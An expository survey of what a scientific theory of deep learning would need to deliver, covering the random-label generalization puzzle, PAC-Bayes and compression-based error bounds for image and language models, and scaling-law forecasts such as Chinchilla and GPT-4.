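# What a satisfactory scientific theory of deep learning would have to deliver

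## What has to be explained, and what could count as a theory

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. Engineers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer changes those numbers in small steps until the function's outputs fit the examples. These functions, called neural networks, now recognize images, translate languages and write software. Engineers found most of the methods by trial and error, and no agreed theory explains why the networks work so well. Researchers also disagree about what such a theory should deliver. Some want proven limits on error, some want forecasts, and others want approximate laws like those of physics or a description of what a given network computes. Many doubt that a general theory is worth looking for.

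### The training set-up

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a deep learning system. The architecture is the form of the function, written f(x; θ), where x is an input such as the pixels of a photograph and θ stands for all the parameters together. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear operation. The data are pairs of inputs and correct answers from some source in the world. The loss, L(θ), is a single number for how far the outputs lie from the correct answers, averaged over the examples. Last comes the learning rule, which in its plainest form is gradient descent:

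θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step and is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

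A single step of gradient descent can be worked out by hand for the function f(x; θ) = θx, which has one parameter. Suppose the only training example is x = 2 with the correct answer 6, and the loss is the squared error, L(θ) = (2θ − 6)². If θ starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2θ − 6) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new value is θ = 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and reduces the loss to 0.64. Training a large network applies the same update to millions or billions of parameters at once.

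The training loss is the average error on the training examples, and the test loss is the average error on new examples from the same source. The generalization gap is the difference between the two. A network generalizes well when this gap is small.

An experimenter can record every parameter, gradient and intermediate value at every step of training, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of building a theory to complexity rather than hidden information. *Thoughts on Learning Mechanics*, a commentary on their paper, adds that physicists usually found special cases before the underlying law, whereas deep learning researchers have the lowest-level law from the start. Yet outside some heavily simplified settings, nobody can derive from the equations and the data that a network will classify 86 percent of unseen images correctly rather than 50 percent.

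### Why a good fit settles so little

The difficulty appears when the example has one more parameter. Let f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂x², with the same single training example. The parameter values (3, 0) and (1, 1) both fit it exactly, but at the new input x = 5 they give 15 and 30. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at a third exact fit, (0.6, 1.2), which gives 33. Since all three fit the training example, the answer depends on the learning rule, and whether that answer is good depends on the true relationship between input and output.

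Modern networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways, including by memorizing it. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, lists the traditional precautions: using a small model, adding a penalty that favours modest parameter values, or stopping training before the fit is perfect. Deep learning practitioners routinely use large models and train them to a perfect fit, and networks still do reasonably well without penalties. The classical upper limits on the generalization gap grow with the number of parameters per training example, so for these networks they are too loose to rule out a gap of any size.

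Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) studied the puzzle experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck" throughout training, and trained the same architectures again with the same hyperparameters. Nothing a network could learn from random labels would help it on new images. The table gives the networks' accuracies in percent, with explicit regularization (the penalties and related devices against memorizing) switched off.

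| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One plain layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

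Randomizing the labels, with nothing else changed, widened the Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy from about 14 percentage points to about 90, with test accuracy at the 10 percent expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels without retuning reached 95.20 percent accuracy on the training images and 0.11 percent on the test images. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a share of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining signal and memorized the rest.

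Any explanation that cites only the architecture, the number of parameters or the learning rule applies equally to networks trained on real labels and on random labels, but only those trained on real labels generalize. Capacity, the range of data that a network can fit, therefore cannot explain generalization by itself. Nor is it enough to say that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of what the architecture could express. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, if that part were simple in the classical sense, training on random labels would have left a high training error.

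Appealing to explicit regularization does not fix the traditional account either. Without regularization, the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about three points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points, but the network still classified 59.80 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Regularized networks could still fit random labels, except for Alexnet with a penalty on large parameter values.

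That leaves inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to choose some of the functions that fit the data over others. In the two-parameter example, gradient descent starting from zero picks the fitting values with the smallest sum of squares, and Zhang and colleagues show that the same holds for linear models in general. But when they added a preprocessing step on a standard set of handwritten digits, the test error halved, from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, while the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Knowing that gradient descent favors small solutions therefore did not let them predict which solution would generalize better.

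The experiment does not refute any theorem. The classical guarantees hold for every possible source of data, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, but a rich class of functions may still do well on the narrower range of sources that suit it. The result leaves room for explanations that take the data into account.

### Three questions

It helps to keep apart why training succeeds, why the result generalizes, and what the network has learned.

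The success of training is also a puzzle. In the one-parameter example, the loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, so small enough steps downhill must reach it. The loss of a deep network has no such shape, and general results about optimization do not guarantee that gradient descent will bring it close to zero. Yet gradient descent usually does, and the random labels slowed it only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reasons training is easy must differ from the reasons the trained network generalizes, since training on random labels was easy but produced no generalization.

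A theory that explains why image classifiers generalize might not explain what a particular one has learned, such as whether it recognizes cats by their ears or by the sofas beneath them. Test accuracy can also be a misleading guide to what a network has learned. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that first trained networks on randomly labelled images and then continued training on fresh ones. The first stage helped later training in some conditions and hurt it in others, so networks whose test accuracy was at chance had still learned something from the images.

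### Four standards and a doubt

Sterkenburg and colleagues quote a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht that leaves open what a successful theory of generalization should do. The main answers differ partly because they start from different questions.

Statistical learning theorists mainly ask why a trained network generalizes. As an answer, they want a proven generalization bound, which is an upper limit on test loss that holds with a stated probability.

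Another group wants to predict the loss of a large training run before anyone pays for it, usually by extrapolating a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs. Their central question is also about generalization, but they ask how well the model will generalize and don't have to explain why.

Simon and colleagues ask for approximate laws derived from the training process, a programme they call learning mechanics. They focus on the course of training and expect an account of generalization to follow from it.

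Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mainly ask what a given trained network has learned. They want an explanation to identify the internal features and steps by which that network computes its outputs.

Sceptics doubt that these questions have general answers, or that anyone needs the answers to build good systems. *Quick Paper Review: There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, posted on the Alignment Forum, describes pessimism about theory as common among the companies' engineers, academic researchers and independent AI safety groups.

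### Worst-case and average-case claims

A worst-case claim holds for every case in a class, while an average-case claim describes what typically happens. In the two-parameter example, the functions that fit the training example give 15 + 15θ₂ at x = 5. Since θ₂ can take any value, the worst-case claim about these functions is that their error has no limit. But if gradient descent starts from small random values centred on zero, its predictions cluster closely around 33. This average-case claim is far more informative, though it covers only this way of starting and training.

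Classical learning theory is worst-case: its guarantees cover every function in the class and every source of data, with an exception only for a small chance of an unlucky training sample. The statistical-physics tradition instead averages over possible data, networks and runs of the algorithm, according to *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* (2023). *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2020) compares the test errors of many classifiers that all fit the same 500 images of handwritten zeros and ones with the error of the worst such classifier. It finds that good classifiers are common among those that fit the data perfectly. A bound on test error that must cover the worst of them will therefore be far above the error of a typical one, even if the bound is as tight as possible.

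Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, took this route in response to the random-label result. They model a network by two quantities: an effective amount of data, which noise reduces, and a "temperature", which rises when training stops early. The model accounts qualitatively for overfitting and sudden changes in generalization.

Average-case analysis gains realism but has to assume what typical data are like, often by supposing that examples come independently from a distribution with a convenient structure. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) recommends mixtures of adversarial and random data as a middle course between worst-case and average-case analysis. Even an accurate average doesn't account for rare failures, and that omission may be acceptable to an engineer planning a training run but unacceptable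 to someone certifying a medical device.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

In the one-parameter example, the shortfall of the output after successive steps is 4, 0.8, 0.16, 0.032. Saying that it shrinks to a fifth at each step describes these values, and anyone can extend the pattern to predict the next one, 0.0064, without knowing what produces it. The explanation is that each step multiplies the shortfall by 1 − 2ηx², which equals 0.2 when η = 0.1 and x = 2. Unlike the pattern alone, the explanation also predicts what happens when conditions change. With η = 0.3, for example, the factor becomes −1.4, and the output overshoots by more at every step.

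It is easy to predict a real network's accuracy without explaining it. The surest way to predict accuracy on new images is to set some labelled images aside from training and count the network's mistakes on them. With 10,000 such images, a standard inequality puts the true accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy, at 95 percent confidence. Nagarajan uses held-out data as his example of predictive power without explanatory power, because the count cannot show how the network came to do well on images it was not trained on. He also distinguishes a third use of a theory, finding better training methods, which may require neither a precise number nor a complete explanation.

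A theory can also explain something without making useful predictions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the classical bounds, though loose, help explain why networks often generalize better when they train on more data. But those bounds are too loose to distinguish a classifier with 86 percent accuracy from one with 50 percent.

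## Proven limits on error as the standard

Some error bounds depend on the particular function that training found, unlike the classical guarantees. Since 2017, researchers have used such bounds to prove informative limits on the error of real networks.

The case for proof as the standard is that the theorems assume little. They typically require that the examples are independent draws from one source and that the loss has a maximum. Most require nothing of the learning rule, so they can be applied without idealizing the training process. Every quantity in the better bounds can also be measured, so anyone with the network and its training data can recompute the limit and compare it with the error on new examples. If networks exceeded the limit more often than the theorem allows, the proof or one of its assumptions would be wrong.

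Theorists call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing, and non-vacuous otherwise. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time, so a non-vacuous bound on a classifier's error must be below 90 percent.

### The simplest bound, step by step

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before looking at m independent examples, and then measures its error on them. The measured error differs from the true error only by luck, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck: the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this probability equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

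true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

This guarantee does not cover a trained network, because training uses the examples to choose the function and so favours functions that happen to do well on them. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next toss correctly.

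The remedy is a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. A theorist can therefore divide the allowance δ among the candidate functions before seeing any data, and give each function h the share δP(h), where the P(h) add up to at most 1. P is called the prior. It need not express a belief about which function is correct, since the guarantee holds for any P that does not depend on the training data, but the guarantee will be tight only if P gives a large share to the function that training eventually finds. Putting δP(h) in place of δ gives

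true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

for every candidate at the same time, however the search among them went.

One way to choose the shares is by description length. Suppose a code assigns each function a string of L(h) bits, and no string is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes 0.69 × L(h). A network must generalize if it fits its training data and its description is short compared with the number of examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice of prior as an instance of Occam's razor.

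The bound is useless if the description is a list of the parameters. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 parameters and was trained on 50,000 images. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, the square-root term is about 19, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even at one bit per parameter, the term is 3.4. If the network fits the training data perfectly, the bound falls below the error rate of random guessing only when the description is shorter than about 117,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per parameter. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points would require a description of no more than about 1,400 bits, the length of 180 characters of plain text.

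Despite these discouraging figures, a description-length bound can distinguish between networks with the same architecture, which capacity cannot. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so any function that reproduces them must have a description at least that long. At that length the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has only memorized. A network trained on real labels might have a much shorter description, but this has to be measured.

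### PAC-Bayes

The bound so far applies to one network with parameters written to a fixed precision. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends it to a distribution Q over functions, from which the user draws a function at random to make predictions. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard theorem, which for error rates reads

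average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

Both averages are over functions drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) and measures how much Q differs from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one function, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem reduces to the earlier bound apart from a small logarithmic term.

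A spread-out Q does not have to specify parameters more precisely than the task requires. Suppose the prior spreads one parameter evenly over an interval of width 20, and the network works equally well anywhere in an interval of width 2. If Q covers the smaller interval evenly, this parameter contributes ln 10, or 2.3, to the divergence. If the network worked only within an interval of width 0.002, the contribution would be 9.2. When the parameters vary independently, their contributions add up, so a network in a broad region of low loss can have a much tighter bound than one whose parameters have to be exact. However, the theorem covers the randomized predictor, which an engineer who trained an ordinary network may not want to use.

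### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used PAC-Bayes to obtain non-vacuous bounds on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They optimized the distribution Q over network parameters to lower the bound, so their guarantee applies to networks with randomly perturbed parameters.

Zhou and colleagues then extended these bounds to ImageNet by compressing the network. They reduced the number of parameters and the number of bits for each one, and used the length of the resulting code as the measure of complexity. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained tighter bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained a network within a small subspace of its parameters, so that a short list of coordinates specified every parameter, and then rounded each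 coordinate to one of a few values.

Bazinet and colleagues recently trained networks with both techniques, and their results show how tight the bounds can now be. A compressed network for MNIST had a test error of 0.89 percent and a guaranteed error below 2.45 percent. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 14.95 and 20.15 percent. Randomized networks with PAC-Bayes bounds did better on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 11.33 percent and a bound of 14.04 percent. But Bazinet and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on 20 to 70 percent of the data, then computed the bound on the rest, counting only the description of the later changes. The compressed changes took about 40 bytes for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, where they improved the network only marginally, if at all. The CIFAR-10 bound therefore came mostly from testing a network on images it had not yet trained on.

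Language models raised a further difficulty because successive words in a text are not independent. The first non-vacuous bounds for them, which Lotfi and colleagues published in 2024, avoided the problem by treating each document as one example. As Finzi and colleagues point out, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so a bound of this kind requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades it. In a second paper that year, Lotfi and colleagues instead used individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time, as data points. This gave them far more data, and they extended the bounds to larger models such as LLaMA2.

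### A language-model bound, term by term

Finzi and colleagues also count tokens, and their bound is simple enough to evaluate by hand. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, in units called nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits for each parameter. The complexity C is the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens, or very nearly

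C = 0.69 × b × N/D

Then, with high probability,

loss of the certified model ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + quantization gap

The quantization gap is the rise in training loss when the parameters are rounded to b bits. The term √(2C) arises because Finzi and colleagues smooth the model's predictions by mixing in a small share of uniform guessing. Without smoothing, a language model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, so the loss has no upper limit and the theorem fails. Σ measures how widely the loss on individual tokens varies around the average loss under the model's own predicted probabilities.

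Their example uses a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and one parameter for every 20 training tokens, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a given amount of computation. C is then about 1/9, and ln V is about 11.

| Term | Size in the illustration (nats) | Change with model size at fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V (random guessing) | 1.22 | none |
| √(2C) (smoothing) | 0.47 | none |
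| Quantization gap | 0.10 | shrinks |
| Σ√C (loss variation) | 0.03 | shrinks |

The terms add up to about 1.8 nats. Since the training loss is about 2, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14 percent for the correct token, a loss of 3.8 to about 2 percent, and a loss of 11 to 0.002 percent. So the bound is far from vacuous, but a much worse model than the one Finzi and colleagues measured would also satisfy it.

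Finzi and colleagues improve on earlier work in the first term. Previous token-level bounds had a leading term proportional to √C ln V, which would be 3.7 nats here instead of 1.2. To get from √C to C, they proved a new inequality in which the uncertainty depends on how much the losses vary as well as on the largest possible loss.

They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training text and intermediate versions are public. For each size, they selected the version that had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, rounded its parameters to 4 bits and computed a bound that holds with 99 percent probability. Rounding failed on the 12-billion-parameter model, so they left it out, and for the two smallest models they interpolated between saved versions. Across the remaining models, both the bound and the training loss fell as model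 size increased. The loss variation followed the fitted formula Σ = 0.27 + 8337 N^(−0.54), where N is the number of parameters, which gives 0.67 at 100 million parameters and 0.39 at a billion.

Yet the two largest terms stay constant when the precision and the ratio of parameters to tokens are fixed. With 4-bit precision and a vocabulary of 50,000, they add about 2 nats for a model of any size. The measured improvement in the gap therefore comes entirely from terms that contribute a fraction of a nat.

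Finzi and colleagues use a different measure of description length to show that the large terms should shrink as well. In their setup, a hypothetical sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training text token by token, using the current network's predictions to shorten the code, and both train their networks on each token after it is sent. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained network. The total length of the code is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the length of the code for the same text under the finished network leaves an estimate of the information in the network itself. For Pythia this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the complexity per token falls with scale, and so does the whole bound. Within the Pythia range, however, this method gives worse bounds than simply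 counting bits, and it would start to give better ones only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument also assumes the shape of the training-loss curve.

The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It applies to the rounded and smoothed model, which in the illustration gives about a tenth of its probability to uniform guessing. It also covers only the next token after contexts from the training text, because the theorem concerns a fresh draw of that token with everything before it held fixed. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that success on this measure should carry over to whole new sequences, but they have not proved it. They also note that the quality of a model's generated text may matter more than its loss on natural text.

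### Bounds on what a pretrained model learns next

When engineers adapt an existing model to a new task, only the adaptation has to be described, provided the model was fixed independently of the new data. The adaptation may be as short as one sentence. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) treat the prompt (the instructions given to a language model) as the function to be certified, and use the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording as the prior. They searched for prompts that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech, using at most 160 labelled comments.

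The best bound on error that Madras and colleagues obtained was 46.8 percent, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2 percent. When they optimized for accuracy alone, the search produced a long prompt listing race, religion and other grounds for prejudice. It made fewer errors on the training comments, but its wording was so improbable that the bound was 163 percent. The short prompt's success depended on the prior, because they had told the language model that the prompt would be about hate speech. Without this hint, the best bound they could get was 88.2 percent.

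In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certify a much larger change. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems and a program rewards the answers it can verify as correct. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems for each.

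One of two obstacles to proving a bound was that a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same problem can receive different answers. Zhu and colleagues drew the random numbers separately from the model, so that each answer is a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model's parameters. Hoeffding's inequality then applies both to the average over problems and to the average over random numbers.

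The second was the size of the update. A standard low-rank adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to a frozen model, was already too large for a non-vacuous bound. The theorem holds however the search was done, so they could train a large adapter first and then teach a tiny one to imitate it. After rounding to five possible values per number, the tiny adapter was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the large one, and kept 84 to 97 percent of its accuracy. Training the tiny adapter without the larger one as a teacher lowered the guarantees by 15 percent on average.

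The guaranteed accuracy, at 95 percent confidence, was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. These are among the tightest bounds for any large model. They apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems, and the calculation assumes that the original Qwen model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. That assumption would be false if Qwen's developers had already trained on some of them, and several of the problem sets, such as the MMLU collection of exam questions, were public years before the model appeared.

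### Bounds for networks as they were trained

All the guarantees so far concern models that were compressed, randomized, smoothed or trained with compression in mind. The older bounds for ordinary, unaltered networks are extremely loose. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated one based on the size of the parameters for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and it gave a maximum error of about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

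Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to have solved the problem for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, the largest with 645 million parameters. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. Their bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts. For an early version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the training error is 13.1 percent, the test error is 23.9 percent, and the tightest bound is 39.6 percent.

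Either the theorem behind this result or its application must contain a mistake. Under that division of the images, the added term is 26.5 percentage points for every network, including ResNet-50, because it does not depend on the network. The bound would therefore guarantee at most 26.5 percent error even for a lookup table that stored the training images and guessed on all others. In the random-label experiment, Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network had a training error of 4.8 percent, so the bound would limit its true error to about 31 percent, but the network did no better than chance.

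Bazinet and colleagues use a safer method, which relies on a second network that already has a good bound on its error. If the original network makes an error on an image, either the second network also makes an error or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore no greater than the second network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires images that neither network has trained on, but these don't need labels unless the bound is on cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss commonly used in training. The table shows their bounds on the original networks' error, in percent, at 99 percent confidence.

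| How the second network gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compression | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| *Test error of the original network* | *0.50* | *5.84* |

The best results come from the method closest to an ordinary test on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement set contained about 9,000 images, and if these had been labelled, Hoeffding's inequality alone would have put the original network's error below about 7.5 percent. The method is therefore most useful where unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive.

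*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives a bound that measures complexity by a model's internal features instead of its parameters. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The candidates are the possible selections of features from the dictionary, and the logarithm of their number replaces the description length. The bound requires text that is collected after both the language model and the autoencoder are fixed. With 70,000 new sequences of 32 tokens, it guaranteed a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, it guaranteed at most 13.60, compared with 17.97.

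The selection of features was hardly sparse. For GPT-2 it included 24,399 of the 24,576 in the dictionary, although only 64 were active at a time. The model is also fixed before the new text arrives, so there is no search to correct for. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly would give a tighter guarantee. For GPT-2 it would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss, while their complexity term adds about 7 bits. They accept the looser bound because they want a guarantee that refers to the model's internal structure, which raises the separate question of whether such a bound explains anything.

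## Forecasts of training results as the standard

Researchers can compute a generalization bound only after training the network, because the formula includes the network's training error. A team about to spend months of computing time on a model wants to predict its performance before training begins.

Forecasts also make a theory easier to test. Once researchers know a result, they can usually find an explanation that fits it, and they can amend that explanation if it fails on the next result. But if they record a forecast before the training run, anyone who has seen it can check whether it was right. Simon and colleagues include prediction among their requirements for a theory because researchers have enough control over neural networks to test every major claim by experiment.

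### The formula for loss

The best-known forecasts use a scaling law for the test loss of a language model that sees each training token once. In the form that Finzi and colleagues use, with N parameters and D training tokens, it is

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, since even a perfect model could not predict every next word with certainty. The other terms are the additional loss from having a finite model and finite data. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the losses of completed runs.

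Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 runs at the company DeepMind. Their rounded constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters reduces the model-size term by about 21 percent. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

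R = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 nats per token (after rounding)

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The same calculation for Gopher gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two models required roughly the same amount of computation. The formula therefore implies that DeepMind should have built a model a quarter of Gopher's size and trained it on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher and scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 percent.

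### How the advice on model size changed

The forecast contradicted the standard advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computing budget. With ten times the budget, an engineer following this result would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

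According to the formula, the loss for a fixed compute budget is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, a small percentage increase in parameters reduces the loss as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. If α and β are nearly equal, as in later fits, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of the budget. With ten times the budget, the best model would be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much text.

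Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate. Engineers normally lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Later replications found other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the embeddings. These parameters convert tokens into numbers and make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

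Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the result of Kaplan and colleagues, then removed its differences from the Hoffmann study one at a time. They identified three causes of the discrepancy: Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings to the size of the model. With these corrected, the results agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues, and carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential. All three mistakes matter most in small models, so they changed the slope of the curve, and the resulting error grew with extrapolation.

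The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues also needed correction. It was one of three ways they estimated the best model size, and it disagreed with the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) refitted the constants to data recovered from a published graph, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's team traced the poor fit of the original formula to an optimization program that had stopped too early.

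The forecast losses hardly changed, but the advice did.

| Quantity | Constants printed in 2022 | Constants refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Loss with Chinchilla's parameters and tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's budget | 32 billion | 73 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter at that size | 93 | 18 |

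The refitted constants agree with the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which engineers had already drawn from Chinchilla and from Hoffmann and colleagues' other two estimates. Near the minimum loss, trading parameters for tokens at fixed compute changes the loss little, so a formula can predict the loss almost correctly and still be off by a factor of two on the best model size.

### A forecast made in advance

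OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts about a very large training run. To forecast the final loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant term to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and measured the loss on its own program code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

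The other forecast was of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems graded by running tests on the model's code. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how difficult they were for smaller models. The report shows an accurate forecast for one group and describes the forecasts for the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

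These results are impressive for such a long extrapolation, but they do not fully provide the public test that the standard is meant to offer. OpenAI published the forecasts together with the outcomes and withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computation, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. The report also describes a task on which earlier models had become worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have given a forecast in the wrong direction.

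### Task scores are harder to forecast than loss

People use language models for tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. A common way to forecast performance on such tasks is to forecast the model's loss and then convert it into a task score with a second fitted curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this method. Scores improved smoothly enough for the curve to fit well on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

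Even the ranking of two training sets depended on the seemingly harmless choice of validation text. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on a common validation set. When the validation text came from C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on the RedPajama collection reached good scores on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, at a higher loss than models trained on C4. When the validation text was program code, the order reversed.

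Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three had different trends in each. In one study, scores on a test of common-sense knowledge rose and fell as the loss improved, while in the other they followed a clean curve. The studies differed in details such as the model architecture and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, appeared to have no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it.

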